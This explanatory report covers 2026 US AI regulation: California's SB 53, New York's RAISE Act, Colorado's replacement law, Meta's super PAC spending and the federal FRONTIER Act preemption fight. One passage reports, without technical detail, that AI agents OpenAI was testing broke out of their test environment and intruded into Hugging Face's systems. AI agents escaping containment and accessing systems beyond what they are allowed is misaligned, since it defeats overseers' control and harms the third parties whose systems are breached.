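If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules at least as strict as those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, California and New York can let companies follow the federal rules instead, though companies would still have to send New York copies of their reports. SB 53 also overrides new rules on catastrophic risk adopted by California cities and counties.

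Rice's complaint is stronger when applied to more states passing laws and each revising its own separately. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and New York's office can add requirements by regulation. By late 2026, California and New York were considering much larger changes.

### Pressure to tighten the frontier laws

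In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Wiener called the narrower law a mistake. Under the act, a break-in that injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage is a critical safety incident only if it meets the test for deception. New York's original definition would probably have covered the hack, because OpenAI described the episode as evidence that agents can "work around technical controls".

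Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported in August that OpenAI wanted a stronger version of the law it had opposed. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch", according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The resulting recommendations, which are not yet law, came out on November 18. They include baseline safety standards, mandatory independent auditors and an emergency power to shut down AI agents, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). They would also cut the deadline for most incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours, making it shorter than New York's.

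That same week California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards in place. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the allegations Newsweek reported could also rest on older consumer protection law, so the suit may not be an attempt to enforce SB 53.

New York can't enforce the RAISE Act until January, but it has been preparing. Its new office, DIGIT, made its first full-time hire in September and opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to pursue violations, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

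New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the original act, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a follow-up, "RAISE Act 2.0", at the end of October. It would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). That threshold would bring back some of the rich companies with little revenue that the March amendment excluded. State-licensed examiners would check companies' risk assessments, and DIGIT could limit the computing power a company uses for training if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Companies would find these controls harder to handle than duplicate paperwork, particularly if California adopted different ones.

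### How Colorado's 2024 act ended

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser in federal court to block the state's 2024 AI act, which had been delayed and was due to take effect in less than three months. According to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026), xAI argued that an AI model is protected expression and that a state telling a company how to build one is therefore regulating speech.

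The Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later, and the court allowed it (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, 2026). The act required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, meaning outcomes that fall more heavily on one race or sex, but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department argued that this combination violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

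No court ruled on either argument. In late April xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked the court to suspend the case while the legislature reconsidered the act, and on April 27 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed. His order was a stay of enforcement that the state itself had requested, not an injunction or a finding on the act's constitutionality. It barred investigations and penalties for alleged violations occurring up to 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). HR Dive (2026) reported that xAI would have 28 days after Colorado adopted new rules or a new law to request that injunction or amend its complaint.

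It is less clear which companies benefited. Bloomberg Government wrote that Colorado would not enforce the law, without limiting this to xAI. ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado* (2026), a weaker source, said that Weiser promised not to investigate or pursue xAI. If the promise covered only xAI, every other company still had to be ready by June 30.

The legislature soon made the question much less important by repealing and replacing the 2024 provisions. Senate President James Coleman and Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, both chambers had passed it by May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new act regulates "automated decision-making technology" in consequential decisions. It drops the duty of care and impact assessments, and relies on notice, explanation and human review. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado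 Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes this as a move from prescriptive risk management to transparency and consumer rights.

Under SB 26-189, the Denver employer whose hiring software ranks older applicants lower must tell applicants about the tool, explain an adverse decision and offer human review. It no longer has to check in advance whether the software ranks applicants this way.

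Supporters presented this as a workable compromise after years of deadlock. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, Coleman said it protected consumers and was "reasonable for businesses to comply with". Businesses had objected to the cost of the old act. An applicant rejected because of a wrong employment date may well care more about correcting the date than about an assessment in the employer's files.

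The case against the change is that an explanation shows each applicant only their own result. A 58-year-old who learns that the software gave her a low score for "recent skills" can't tell that it did the same to most people her age. Finding that pattern requires comparing results across all applicants, and the 2024 act gave that job to the companies that had the data. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology already considered the 2024 act's enforcement provisions weak, and Colorado has now removed the duty to compare results. A rejected applicant who sues under older discrimination laws will have to find the pattern herself.

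## The PAC's spending and the preemption fight up to December 2026

Meta put $45 million into the PAC and $20 million into its separate California committee, its biggest investment in elections so far. The New York Times reported the start of the spending on February 18, 2026, five months after the PAC launched. Two groups funded by the PAC also became publicly known that month. Forge the Future Project, led by Brian Baker, backs Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow backs Democrats. Meta lists all four groups on its political engagement page and says they support state candidates "aligned with Meta's policy priorities".

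More than a third of the money later went back to Meta. The PAC refunded $22 million in July and August, nearly half of what it had received, and the California committee refunded $3 million in August. The New York Times first reported the refunds on October 16, and Anastasakos (2026) summarized the story the next day in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. The PAC's poor results in Illinois may have been a reason, but Meta may also have had other plans for the money.

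### The first races

Forge the Future Project spent more than $1.2 million in Texas before the Republican primaries in March, according to campaign filings described in Waltens's *Meta-Backed PAC Pumps Over $1.2 Million into Texas Republican Primaries*. About $495,000 supported Kelly Hancock, a candidate for comptroller, the state's chief tax collector. The group spent between $152,000 and $194,000 on each of three state Senate candidates, Trent Ashby, David Cook and Brett Ligon. Its spending on eight state House candidates ranged from just under $9,000 for Janie Lopez to nearly $38,000 each for Cole Hefner and Cody Harris.

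Hancock's first ad was about low taxes and better schools. It mentioned neither AI nor data centers, according to a Houston Chronicle story excerpted in The Weaker Party's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026). The Chronicle did not yet have the full ads for Ashby and Ligon.

Other AI groups do the same. Leading the Future, the super PAC network backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and by Andreessen Horowitz, is separate from Meta's groups and focuses on Congress. The Texas Tribune found that most ads from AI super PACs in Texas congressional races did not mention AI. It also cited polls in which most voters were skeptical of AI and did not want data centers in their communities, which gives AI companies a good reason to advertise about other issues, such as taxes.

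In Illinois, Making Our Tomorrow spent about $750,000 supporting four candidates in Democratic primaries for the state legislature, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*. Paul Kendrick won the nomination for a Chicago seat, while Aja Kearney, Adam Braun and sitting representative Jamie Andrade lost. A PAC funded by the betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel had also backed the three losing candidates. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $2.5 million on two Illinois candidates for Congress, one of whom won.

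The PAC's reported spending in Texas and Illinois comes to about $2 million, less than a tenth of the $23 million it kept after the refunds. One win in four is a bad result, but the sample is too small to show whether Meta's spending works.

Meta spent more in California, where its committee put about $1.2 million behind Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. Meta and Google each gave $5 million to another committee, California Leads, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). In *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026), Johnson and Kimelman calculated from campaign disclosures that tech interests supplied at least 20 percent of all contributions to outside groups in the state's legislative races. Most candidates favored by Silicon Valley donors in the California primaries lost, according to KQED's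 *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results*, though that finding covers the whole industry, not just Meta.

### The spending and the three state laws

None of the PAC's reported spending could have decided a vote on SB 53, the RAISE Act or Colorado's law. Newsom signed SB 53 and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in 2025, before the PAC's first ads ran. New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 and Colorado replaced its law in May, but the PAC's reported spending was on races in Texas, Illinois and California.

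Money can still influence lawmakers who are already in office. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, which studies money in politics, told The Texas Tribune that after heavy spending by an industry, policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry by going against them". He was talking about Congress, but the same could be true in Sacramento, where the legislature was still considering SB 53 when Meta announced its California committee in August 2025. The legislature still passed the bill, but dropped the independent audits first. Meta's pledge may have contributed to that, but the industry was also lobbying against the bill at the time, and no evidence ties the pledge to any particular change.

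### Data centers as a motive

Data centers also gave Meta a reason to care who wins state office. The company owns AI data center campuses in Texas, where officials disagree over whether to regulate such projects for straining the state's water supply. The leaders of both chambers of the Texas legislature have made data centers a priority for the 2027 session. Anastasakos wrote that Meta's groups were particularly active in primaries in states considering data center moratoriums or AI legislation. In California, tech companies lobbied on half a dozen data center bills.

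The money for Hancock fits this motive better than it fits a campaign against AI safety bills. The Texas comptroller doesn't vote on legislation, but the office certifies data centers for a state sales tax exemption. The donations to legislative candidates fit either motive, because legislators will vote on both subjects. Waltens noted that Meta had not publicly detailed its legislative priorities in Texas.

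### Meta's defense and its critics

Meta told reporters its California money would help elect candidates of any party who "support and defend the American tech industry". The company says on its political engagement page that it makes no campaign contribution "with the expectation that Meta will receive something in return". Industry advocates told Johnson and Kimelman that tech companies are speaking up for themselves like any other interest group.

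Critics call the spending an attempt to buy the California legislature. Campaign Legal Center, which favors stricter campaign finance law, makes the fullest version of their case in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). It argues that a handful of very rich companies and investors drown out everyone else in deciding how government regulates them, and that a super PAC can determine who can run a viable campaign. The donors behind its headline figure of $180 million include OpenAI, Anthropic and their executives, but not Meta, so the argument applies to Meta only by extension. The argument is arguably strongest for state races, because a few hundred thousand dollars goes much further there than in a race for Congress.

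Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that AI groups mostly back candidates who already agree with them: "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits." With this strategy, Meta can get what its critics fear without buying votes or asking legislators for promises, as long as enough of these candidates win.

### Preemption after the moratorium

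Efforts in Washington to override state AI laws continued after the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025. That November, House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, and Trump urged them to do so. The leaders dropped the plan in early December after objections from both parties.

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The ban applies to "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid to build its networks, so it is narrower than the condition Ted Cruz proposed in June.

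An executive order directs federal agencies, but it can't cancel a state law. The task force has to sue and persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado in April 2026, but the state replaced the act before any court ruled on it. The threat of litigation may have helped prompt the change, although Colorado legislators had been trying to revise the law since 2025.

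The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The theory is that a company deceives its customers if a state forces it to change an accurate answer. The FTC issued a proposed statement in July 2026. Such a statement can guide the agency's enforcement and give companies an argument in court, but judges don't have to accept it. The theory mainly threatened laws like Colorado's 2024 act, which the state had already repealed by July. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to publish documents and report incidents, but don't dictate a model's answers.

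On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress in a legislative framework to override state laws imposing "undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework has no effect on state law unless Congress acts on it.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. For three years, it would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this ban could displace three state laws on frontier developers. Trahan's office acknowledged in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the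 bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft would also have overridden a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23 with four cosponsors, two from each party. Its preemption covers only the catastrophic risks that the bill itself regulates. According to Trahan's office, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June version.

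Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace the state rules with federal ones, which are tougher in several respects. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 53. A developer counts as "large" if over the previous three years it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimums and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it.

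A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and spends at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. Meta would almost certainly qualify. It would have to retain a federally licensed verification organization that could access its unredacted records at any time. The organization would judge whether the company had reduced a model's risks enough for the expected benefits to outweigh them. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act contains this standard. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use.

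The bill's penalties are also larger than SB 53's, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Breaking the bill's transparency, audit or verification rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million. Defying an emergency order from the Secretary could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Releasing the weights of an existing model can also count as a substantial modification, which would require a new transparency report. Meta would get uniform rules, but they would regulate its frontier models more strictly than California does now.

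### What Section 9(b) would bar

Section 9(b) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas of catastrophic risk, namely transparency, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the section targets. It also says states would keep their general laws, protections for minors, rules on how companies and individuals use AI, and control of their own purchasing.

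A state might argue that an existing law isn't a "new" obligation, which would leave SB 53 in force. The sponsors' summary suggests otherwise because it lists existing statutes as targets, but a court interpreting the act would start with the text.

Trahan proposed a major change on November 19. Her revised summary turns Section 9(b) into floor preemption, a federal minimum that replaces weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones standing, Broadband Breakfast reported. She has not released the full text. The two versions would probably affect the main state rules as follows:

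| State rule | July bill | November proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and model reports (California, New York) | Barred | Survive if more protective than the federal rules |
| Incident reports within 72 hours (New York) | Barred | Survive if more protective |
| Mandatory independent audits (recommended in California) | Barred | Allowed if more protective |
| Whistleblower protections (California) | Survive, as they are outside the three areas | Survive |
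| Notice, explanation and human review (Colorado) | Survive, as a rule on the use of AI | Survive |

In November, California officials recommended an emergency power to shut down AI agents. It is harder to say whether federal preemption would block this power. A shutdown order is not a transparency, auditing or reporting rule, so even the July bill might allow it. But a company could argue that Congress had given that decision to the Secretary of Commerce and left no room for the states.

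A floor would also raise the question of which law is more protective. Suppose a state required faster incident reports than the federal government but accepted less detail in them. Courts that compared the laws as a whole could find either one more protective. If they instead compared each duty separately, companies would have to follow a mixture of federal and state rules, much like the patchwork they complain about now.

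The floor would give up much of what the sponsors first promised. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented the bill as "a uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Under a floor, a company could still face stricter requirements in California or New York, the states whose laws the industry most wants to displace.

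### The midterms and the two tracks

Democrats won the House in November 2026, so Trahan will be in the majority when the new Congress meets in January and will have more leverage over the next version. She announced the floor proposal about two weeks after the election, though that doesn't prove the election caused the change. H.R. 9925 was still in committee and will expire with the current Congress unless both chambers pass it first. A new version would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. He has asked for a minimally burdensome standard, which is hard to reconcile with a floor that lets states go further.

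The PAC had no direct part in that result. Its charter limits it to state and local races, so it could help elect the legislators who write future bills like SB 53, but not the members of Congress who might override those laws. Leading the Future works at the federal level and says it will support candidates who want a national framework instead of separate state rules. Brockman has reportedly canceled a planned $25 million donation to that group.

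Meta has other ways to reach Congress, including its own lobbyists and a federal committee, Meta PAC, that gives to candidates. It also belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which is fighting state AI legislation and pushing for federal preemption. The association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. In Washington it argues that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends on its assumptions about growth. Meta says that membership in a group doesn't mean it endorses every position the group takes.

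Success in state elections can also weaken the case for federal preemption. If the PAC helped elect enough friendly legislators to stop new AI laws, Congress would have less of a patchwork to fix, whereas the case for preemption would grow stronger if the PAC failed and more states passed conflicting laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would make state elections matter less for frontier safety, though Meta would still have to deal with states on child safety, privacy and data centers. If Congress set only a federal floor instead, states could keep adding stricter frontier rules, and Meta would have as much reason as before to care who sits in their legislatures.
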